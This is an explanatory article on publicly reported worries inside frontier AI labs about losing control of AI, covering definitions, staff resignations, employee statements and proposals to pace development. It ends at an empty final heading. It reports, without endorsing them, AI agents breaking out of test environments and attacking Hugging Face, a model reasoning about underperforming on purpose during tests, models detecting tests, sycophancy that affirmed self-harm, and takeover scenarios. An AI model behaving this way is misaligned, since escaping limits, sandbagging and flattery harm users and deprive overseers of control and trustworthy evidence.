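# Concerns inside AI laboratories about losing control of their systems: what has been publicly reported

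## What losing control means and how the public learns what lab staff think

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The worry is older than the AI industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written for governments, traces it back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Many of the people who now warn about losing control work, or recently worked, at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their warnings appear in open letters, resignation posts, essays and a prospectus for investors. They do not all mean the same thing by loss of control, and some of these documents are much better evidence than others.

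### Three things the phrase covers

Loss of control has no agreed definition. For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) searched the literature for one and found none. The two definitions with the broadest backing differ on whether the loss must be hard to reverse. In the *International AI Safety Report*, the term covers only cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could be temporary. Usage is looser still. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study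 of how to spot loss-of-control events from public sources, called the term "poorly defined to date". Read literally, the term would cover a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails.

Stix and colleagues proposed a scale instead. "Deviation" causes some harm but is easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They argue that without such a scale, people will raise false alarms over small events and miss real warning signs. But the scale sorts events by the harm they do, and much of what lab staff describe has not harmed anyone yet. Separating three situations is more helpful for understanding their statements.

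Losing control can mean that a system acts outside its limits in a test. Developers test new models in closed environments, and a model may find a way out or reach files it had no permission to touch. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents left their test environments in 2026 and broke into the software platform Hugging Face. Such an event leaves logs that outside investigators can read, and the developer can regain control.

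In another, developers can no longer tell what their system is doing or why, even though nothing has escaped. Anthropic described this possibility to investors in October 2026. It wrote that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that its ability to measure how well those models follow its intentions "may decline", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors, including staff of the main labs, describes a related problem. Developers now use AI to oversee AI, and the humans "may struggle to understand and verify the system of oversight itself". A company could be in this position for months without any harm, but it wouldn't be able to tell whether harm was on its way.

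Losing control can also mean a lasting takeover, where AI systems hold power over things that matter and people cannot take it back. Casper and Mindermann allow that systems might actively undermine the measures meant to contain them, or that people might hand over decisions bit by bit until they can no longer reclaim them. The *International AI Safety Report* concentrates on the first route and lists three conditions for it: the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. Experts disagree about nearly every part of this. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that systems will never gain these abilities or that monitoring will catch the bad behaviour first. In July 2026 Casper and Mindermann still judged current abilities insufficient for a full loss of control, though they saw growing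 evidence for separate ingredients such as evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

These situations are connected, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. A break-out during a test is evidence about the risk of takeover to the extent that it shows what the system was trying to do and how long the developer took to notice. Readers may learn almost nothing about that risk from a headline that a company "lost control of its AI", even if the headline describes the break-out accurately.

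### The vocabulary of the labs

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching. Misalignment is the failure of this, and it can happen without malice or obvious carelessness. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a system trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the system went to the old place.

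An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by taking actions on computers, with little human supervision. An agent can delete a file or break into someone else's server by mistake, whereas a chatbot's mistake is a bad answer that somebody still has to act on.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers read this text, called the chain of thought, to check on the model. Much of monitoring, the wider practice of watching a model's reasoning and actions to catch unwanted behaviour, relies on the chain of thought. In one sample in the *International AI Safety Report*, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its chain of thought that the task might be a test of alignment and that doing badly on purpose might be advantageous.

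Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their own successors. It is a matter of degree and has already begun. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). RSI could make control harder because a misaligned model could pass its faults on to the next one, a danger Anthropic also listed for investors. Some lab staff respond by calling for pacing, which means deliberately limiting, across companies, how fast the most capable AI is developed.

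A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. It usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Stix and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's framework covers abilities that could help a system "undermine human control". Companies can revise their own frameworks. A safety case is a newer and more demanding document that presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

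### What the public can read, and how far to trust it

Developers keep most of what they know about their products proprietary, which the *International AI Safety Report* lists among the main obstacles to managing the risks. Because outsiders cannot observe the labs' work directly, the public has to rely on documents produced by people with their own motives.

A signed statement ties people to an exact wording. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the GitHub user akrolsmir copied the first-day signatory list of the July 2026 employee statement on slowing AI development. It had 1,134 signers, 267 of whom had withheld their names. Readers can look up only the named signers and have to take the rest on trust. By the next day the total had passed 1,200, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Such a count gives the minimum number of employees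 who accept the statement, but not their share of the workforce, because nobody outside knows who read it and declined. Organisers who want many names also write something that many people can accept, so the signers may agree on little else.

People who resign usually give something up, which makes their sincerity harder to doubt, but their resignations are weaker evidence of what other staff think. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. This shows what Coxon thought his colleagues believed. NPR found many researchers who shared the concern or some variation of it, and some who did not. Contented employees don't post farewell threads, so public resignations overrepresent worried staff. Non-disparagement agreements, which forbid former employees to criticise the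 company, can have the opposite effect, because the silence they produce looks like contentment.

Executives know more about their company than almost anyone, but they also have more at stake in its public image. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. This appears to go against OpenAI's interests. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, which quotes the essay, also quotes the New York legislator Alex Bores on technology companies that say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for mandatory outside audits. An essay isn't a binding commitment, and about the only way to check it is to compare it with what the company lobbies for and what it releases.

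Surveys can reach people who would never post or resign. Asking a known group the same question and publishing how many answered is the only way to learn what proportion hold a view, though the wording and missing replies can distort the result. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, cited a poll as evidence of public concern in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. A respondent worried about jobs could have answered yes as easily as one worried about extinction. In a survey of lab staff, employees may wonder who will read their answers if their employer runs it, and if an outsider runs it, those who reply may be the worried ones.

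System cards and risk reports are documents in which a developer publishes test results and its judgement of a model's risks. They contain measurements that no outsider could have made, but the developer also picks the tests, judges the results and wants to release the product. Even when testing is honest, Casper and Mindermann point out, the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model might do. They cite April 2025, when OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how excessively GPT-4o flattered users, to the point of affirming self-harm in some cases. Models also now regularly recognise test prompts as tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it once was.

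Reporters use unnamed sources to learn what a company would rather keep private. Most sources for *DeepMind and Google*, an account of the struggle between the lab and its owner, stayed anonymous because they were not authorised to speak. Readers of such stories cannot tell a senior engineer from a junior one with a grudge, so they have to rely on the outlet's judgement. Sometimes the document behind a story is published later. Reuters described an early version of Anthropic's prospectus about a month before the public could read it, and the story was right in substance. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) put the risk section at 80 pages, while Associated Press' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) counted 93 in the published filing. Press coverage can also serve named sources poorly. The State of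 AI, a commentary site, complained that most headlines about a warning from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, left out his caveat that current models pose low risk.

Companies that sell shares are legally required to disclose the risks they know of in securities filings. Anthropic's filing refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and, as Nolan notes, acknowledges that this concern exists inside the company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the filing's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The length should not be given too much weight, because lawyers draft these sections to protect the company from later lawsuits and list whatever might go wrong, from the loss of key staff to the end of humanity. The filing is also a sales pitch, in which the founders present Anthropic as a company that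 exists in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers. It shows that the company was unwilling to leave the risk out, but not how likely its leaders think the risk is.

Court records vary more in reliability. Sworn testimony and internal messages can reveal things that no company would publish, but a complaint gives only one side's account, and if the parties settle, no court rules on whether it is true.

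### The worry before 2023

Outsiders know about DeepMind's early fears largely from its founders' recollections and the press. Co-founder Shane Legg told TIME that he used to bring up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can, and its dangers, to see how people would react. Many found the subject "completely bonkers". In 2011 Legg put even odds on human-level machine intelligence by 2028. Google bought the company in January 2014, and DeepMind set up an ethics board. By January 2016 the public knew about the fears but not what the company was doing about them. The Guardian had asked several times who sat on the board and received one answer on the record, that month, when the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that the board had convened and was "an internal board".

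OpenAI left a fuller public record. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit and said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI "could damage society if built or used incorrectly". Co-founder Greg Brockman was more specific in *The OpenAI Mission*, where he listed an AGI "pursuing goals misspecified by its operator" (now called misalignment), malicious people subverting the system, and an economy that grows without improving human lives.

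In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also expressed concern that late-stage AGI development could become a race between developers "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The company also capped its investors' returns, and OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the cap as a way to remove the incentive to deploy "something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

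These documents are evidence of what the founders feared, but they tell us little about how the company behaves now. Fortune (2026) reports that in late 2024 OpenAI took $6.6 billion from investors on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it restructured into a more conventional for-profit company without the cap. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (2026) calls the company's newer principles a complete reversal of its position on competing with rivals.

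On 30 May 2023 the heads of three rival labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the same one-sentence statement. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, also signed, but no leader from Meta did. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. They kept the statement short on purpose. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. But the short text does not mention control, so someone afraid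 of terrorists with an AI-designed virus could sign it as readily as someone afraid of the AI itself.

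## The view that labs should stop, and the researchers who resigned

Some people who fear losing control of AI think frontier labs should stop making their models more capable until somebody knows how to control the result. In 2026 the most widely read case for this came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and explained why in seven posts on X. Five days later the first post had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026).

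### What Coxon said

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. At OpenAI, he wrote, "many have not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes", according to the text of the thread that NDTV reproduced. He said that staff at Anthropic did understand the stakes but were still "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly.

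The charge against Anthropic is odder, since ignorance can't explain what the company does. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected it to happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought his colleagues' fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped them justify pushing ahead. He considered the safety work at both labs inadequate for the pressure it was under, though Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he never called it fake.

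Coxon gave two reasons for leaving in TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*: things were speeding up, and they were not under control. No single discovery prompted his decision. He told Axios that models now detect when somebody is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also told the Wall Street Journal that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*.

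He wanted researchers still at the labs to think about what they were about to do. He asked whether they wanted to start "a superintelligent RL run without a rigorous understanding of its mind". (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability.) He said they could carry on with their work or "take this moment to call for different conditions". He didn't ask anyone to resign, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, took this as a call for other employees to follow his lead. People who still work at a lab are probably better placed to demand different conditions than people who have left.

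He was also more hesitant about stopping than the headlines suggest. He wrote that preventing a global race "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". As worded, that ban would let companies keep selling the models they already have. He was also optimistic about coordination, because the attack on Hugging Face had made "pacing agreements between U.S. labs more viable", NPR reported. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI, goes much further. It thinks work on AI should stop indefinitely because alignment will take so long, according to the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*.

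Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon failed to say what anyone is supposed to do. That seems a little harsh, since Coxon proposed a ban, but he did not say in the thread who would impose it, how anyone would check that companies obeyed, or what would have to happen before it ended.

### How good a witness he is

Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out that nobody can verify this independently. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* offers some support, describing dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI as sounding "increasingly spooked" in conversations over several months. But those people are anonymous too, and readers can't tell how many of them were executives.

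Any gap between what executives feared privately and what they said publicly also shrank quickly. According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Having said that on television, Amodei is hard to accuse of hiding much, but Coxon may still have been right about what executives were doing on the day he posted.

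His knowledge of Anthropic came from a short stay. He told Axios he had been there four months, but TechSpot dates his move from OpenAI to July 2026, which would make it ten weeks at most. He worked on making models more capable, not on a safety team. In favor of his credibility, he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and he still holds equity in OpenAI, whose value would presumably fall if improving models were banned.

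Goertzel doubts the story that Coxon was a programmer who became frightened by his own work. In 2021, before he worked on any frontier model, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change how politics is done. The next year he reportedly won a scholarship from a foundation that is a main funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can. Many people in the movement regard AI as the greatest danger. Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but thinks a network of allies orchestrated the publicity. According to paddo, the Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before the thread went up, which is how a press embargo normally works.

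If Goertzel is right about Coxon's biography, Coxon's case is weaker evidence that working on frontier models turns people against them. Coxon had told NPR that his concerns came from seeing firsthand how fast the systems improve, but someone who was already worried when he arrived would probably find the same progress alarming. His biography doesn't show whether his colleagues share his fear, though, and some of them answered that question within a day.

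We can learn even less from the size of his audience. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February had drawn about a million views, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference between the two audiences to the public having turned against data centres in the meantime. He also cites research on how repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones.

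### Two colleagues who agreed with him and stayed

Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...", and that it was not clearly on track to get one. In another post, also quoted by NDTV, he said his worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which was happening faster than the company had expected.

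Hubinger confirmed less of the thread than much of the coverage implied. He agreed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone. He did not agree that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly, and said it is "trying its best", which is close to the opposite. He also gave a longer time scale. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, around 2030, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. The summary at the top of paddo's post confuses the two and applies Hubinger's figure to "this decade". His figure is a personal estimate, and someone who holds it can still think that humanity will most likely survive.

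Samuel Marks, who posted in a personal capacity, went further than Hubinger in describing the mood. Nolan reports that he leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, while Axios calls him the company's scalable-oversight lead and The Washington Times (2026) calls him a safety researcher. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down". Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton, a third Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

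Marks's comment about seniority fits Coxon's claim about private fear, but it is an impression unsupported by numbers. Senior staff may be more worried because they see more, including unreleased models, or they may have been worried all along, at least at Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety concerns.

Neither man said much in his reply to defend staying. Marks said the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, but he did not say these were good reasons. Hubinger had written in an older comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that he thinks Anthropic is "very good", and told readers to bear in mind that he works there. Stanciuc infers that Hubinger accepts that a lab that stops hands the lead to whoever worries least, which is the reasoning Coxon could no longer work under.

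The difference between Coxon's and Hubinger's jobs may matter as much as any difference in their beliefs. When a pretraining researcher quits, a lab has one fewer person making its models more capable. An alignment researcher who quits leaves the lab with one fewer person looking for the missing plan, and probably loses access to the models that most need studying. Coxon and Hubinger could therefore agree completely about the danger and still be right to make opposite choices.

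### The argument for stopping, step by step

Neither Coxon nor Marks wrote out a formal argument, but their posts together supply the steps of one:

1. AI is becoming more capable very fast, and the labs are heading for systems that improve themselves.
2. Nobody has a reliable way to align such systems. What exists, in Marks's words, is "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".
3. Competition prevents any one company from waiting until a reliable method exists.
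4. To continue is therefore to gamble with everyone's lives, and the labs should stop improving their models.

A person can conclude that labs should stop without thinking that disaster is likely. A one-in-ten chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive, almost none of whom agreed to take the risk. Coxon wrote that the gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", and that rushing through alignment should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". By that standard, the labs would have to show that every slower route is worse, which is much harder than showing that racing might turn out well.

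In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport questions the speed of progress. He recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. This is a fair reminder that insiders can be confident and wrong about dates, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that progress is fast now. Nolan reported that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time.

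Executives at both companies dispute, or at least soften, the step about alignment. They say more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, though Nolan adds that the consequences can be worse when such a model does not. They also hope stronger models will work out how to make their successors safe. Someone who wants the labs to stop can reply that "most of the time" is a poor standard for a system that nobody could switch off after a failure, and that the labs would be trusting a model with the alignment problem before they knew whether that model was aligned. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shares the executives' hope but still wants the labs to slow down.

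Goertzel traces the usual argument that a badly aligned superintelligence would be so dangerous to two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could have any goal, including a terrible one. The other is that almost any goal, pursued hard enough, gives a system reason to gather resources and push aside whatever is in the way. People who reject either idea can accept that alignment is unsolved without expecting a catastrophe. Goertzel calls the wider belief system "unpleasantly weird".

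Supporters of pacing argue that competition need not prevent caution. In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei favoured pacing and wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", which paddo contrasts with Coxon's temporary ban. Coxon agrees with Amodei that agreements between labs have become more feasible, but they disagree about how much time alignment needs. Pacing can provide enough time if alignment needs only a few extra months or years, but if nobody knows how long it will take, slowing down only postpones the moment when the labs have to stop or gamble.

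Anthropic has traditionally accepted most of the argument for stopping, but not its conclusion. It reasons that if a careful lab stops, a careless one will take the lead and the world will be worse off. This is a serious objection to one company stopping alone, but a much weaker one to a ban on every company, where the dispute is over whether governments would agree to it. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed barring AI models whose powers exceed human capabilities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. In the same report, President Trump responded to questions about safety by talking about China, saying, "Whoever wins with AI wins".

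### Earlier departures and their reasons

Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-related departure or mass statement from frontier labs since 2023. His list includes Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about risk, and Jan Leike, who left OpenAI a year later and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman note in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Anthropic began with OpenAI employees who left over safety. This complicates the view that resignations slow the race, because those employees founded one of the two companies that Coxon now accuses of racing.

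Lists like this also tend to group together people who left for different reasons. In February 2026, press round-ups grouped the departures of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic, Zoë Hitzig from OpenAI and several people from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as a single exodus over safety.

Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. In the letter quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he wrote that the world was in peril, "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from a series of interconnected crises. He also complained that he had seen at work how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", and that employees constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most. This complaint could reflect fear of losing control of AI or disillusionment with working life at a fast-growing company. Coxon made a specific claim about self-improving AI, and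 the lines quoted here from Sharma contain nothing so specific, although paddo describes the two resignations as carrying the "same warning".

Hitzig's reasons were clearer and had little to do with loss of control. In a New York Times essay quoted by BBC News, she wrote that people tell chatbots about their medical fears, their relationships and their beliefs about God, and that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". She also feared that OpenAI might already be eroding its own principles to maximise engagement. The danger she described comes from a company that controls its product and uses it against its customers, which a rule about advertising could address but a ban on more capable models would not. The people who left xAI belong in a count of safety resignations only if they gave safety as their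 reason, and a list of names can't establish that.

Paul Christiano said he left OpenAI in 2021 to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions in alignment, and that OpenAI "isn't the best" place for that, according to Fortune (2023). He went on to run the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. His departure is also easy to misread because he has since warned publicly about an AI takeover.

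According to Fortune, Christiano in 2023 put the chance of an AI takeover in which most humans die at 10 to 20%, and the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at up to 50%. Amodei, Pachocki and Coxon could all believe the risk is that high, so the estimates alone do not establish that Christiano wants the labs to stop.

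## The view that all labs should slow down together

Many people at frontier labs share Coxon's fear but don't want their own company to stop, because a less careful lab would take the lead. They want a way for every lab to slow down at once. Anthropic raised the idea in June 2026, more than a thousand lab employees signed a request for it in July, and in November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a number that labs could use to set a common limit.

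### Why no lab wants to go first

Axios described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory example in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two labs each decide whether to race or to slow down. Both would rather slow down together than race together, because a race raises the risk of a disaster that would hit them both. But a lab that races while its rival slows down wins the market, and a lab that slows down while its rival races loses the market and still faces almost all of the danger. Each lab is therefore better off racing whatever the other does, so both race.

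The labs may not have these preferences. An executive who believes that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, its makers included, has little to gain from building it first. That executive would most like everybody to slow down, and would keep racing only out of doubt that the others will. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it is easier to fix than a prisoner's dilemma because reliable information about rivals is enough. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each lab would cheat even if it knew that the others were complying, so a slowdown also needs somebody who can punish cheating. The lab leaders' proposals cover information in much more detail than punishment.

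### June and July: a request for tools

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. It cited evidence of recursive self-improvement inside the company. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* quotes Anthropic's view that braking AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing", if it were possible. The following Monday Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI called for an international organisation to coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". But in the same post they wrote that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and that building an automated researcher was one of the company's main goals.

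The employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. The signers saw a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked the US government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to be able to pause later, but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

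Nolan found the wording careful and slightly vague, and it leaves readers to guess what the tools are. They might include technical tools that let an inspector confirm what a lab is training without seeing its trade secrets, and governance tools such as a treaty or an agency with the power to call a slowdown.

The list of signers grew from 1,134 names at launch to 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Some of the labs' leaders supported the letter along with their staff. The signers included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment Anca Dragan, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now has his own lab. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the language. Some signers went much further when they wrote for themselves. Leo Gao of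 OpenAI compared what was coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", as Axios reported.

Signing required nothing of the companies right away, since the slowdown would come only after somebody had built the tools. But the request fits the argument. If no lab can slow down alone without falling behind, then asking one lab to do so is pointless, and asking for tools is the sensible first step.

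The usual objection is that a slowdown in the United States alone would hand China the lead. American labs and policymakers fear this outcome, which is the same prisoner's dilemma that companies face, but between countries. The signers asked for an international effort, and some experts suggested to Nolan a deal like those on nuclear arms, in which each side limits itself and checks the other. Checking would be harder than it is for missiles, which inspectors can count. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but from the outside they can't easily tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

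A deal among the leading labs would also not cover models that anyone can download and keep training. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, Microsoft and other companies published a letter defending such open-weight models. The letter has 235 corporate signatories, including OpenAI, which signed later. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, doesn't see a conflict. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), he wrote that most open models do not compete at the frontier and that safety rules should apply only to the handful of labs that do. That works as long as the other developers stay behind. If only the leaders slow down, the others catch up, and the agreement has to cover more and more developers to have any effect.

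### September: what the extra time would be for

A slowdown is only worth having if someone uses the time to work on the unsolved problem of alignment. Pachocki (2026) gave the fullest account of that problem in *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September. He distinguished goal alignment, which is whether a system tries to do the task it is given, from value alignment, which is whether it keeps to broad principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is unfamiliar. He thinks value alignment matters most in the long run. It is difficult because smarter systems face situations less and less like their training, and developers can't be sure that the values they taught will generalise.

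Labs have two main methods, and he considers both fragile. One is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average but depends on training having covered the right situations. In the attack on Hugging Face, he wrote, OpenAI's agents refrained from tricking people but broke other limits they had learned elsewhere. The other method is to build on what a model absorbed in pretraining, for example by training it further on text that encourages well-behaved thinking. But if later training pushes the model towards very hard objectives, it can learn to distort its good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever works.

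Pachocki wanted labs to direct their increasingly automated research at alignment and to coordinate on slowing down where that wasn't enough. He did not conclude that they should stop. He pointed out that the best advances in alignment have come from general progress in AI. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its training. A complete halt might therefore also stop the research it was meant to protect. He also wanted companies' own safety frameworks to become "widely mandated safety bars", and suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

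Pachocki wrote that OpenAI aims its research at recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. But he added that he did not mean that greatly speeding up was "the right collective action we should take".

Three days later Lehane announced that OpenAI would work with other labs on common standards "with or without government support". He also wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today". Within days, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen". They were probably describing the same facts, since Lehane was talking about AI systems that run the whole process alone and Amodei about systems that do a growing share of it. A rule that takes effect when self-improvement begins would need to specify which of these counts.

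In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that two developments had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which suggested to him what a more capable group of agents with the same faults might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

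Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown earlier. Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and others called for a six-month pause in 2023, but Amodei thinks it made little sense then because researchers would have had no use for the time. Models could not yet sustain a deception or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do go wrong in ways researchers can learn from. He wrote that if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities, they could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable answer to people who ask what a pause would be for, but it also means he was willing to wait until models were dangerous enough for researchers to learn from them.

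Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with much the same access as employees and report on whether it keeps its promises. Government supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Next, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some of this is "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

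The evaluators are the strongest part of the plan because they handle verification, which every other commitment depends on. If they work as intended, rivals don't have to rely on Anthropic's own account. But the evaluators can only report what they see, and Amodei could not commit any company besides his own.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race to the bottom makes things worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that preserves the current ranking benefits the leader. The leader's advantage is a good reason to want someone else to set the pace, but a weaker reason to reject a slowdown. It also doesn't explain why Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, responded favourably.

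Amodei said that pacing could leave the American lead over China intact, but this depends on arithmetic that he did not spell out. In his follow-up essay in November, he wanted the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict what American technology China can buy and are meant to preserve the lead. But if the lead is a matter of months and alignment needs an extra year or two, a slowdown long enough for alignment would use up the democracies' lead. China would then have to slow down as well, at the request of a country that was trying to keep it behind.

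### What perplexity measures

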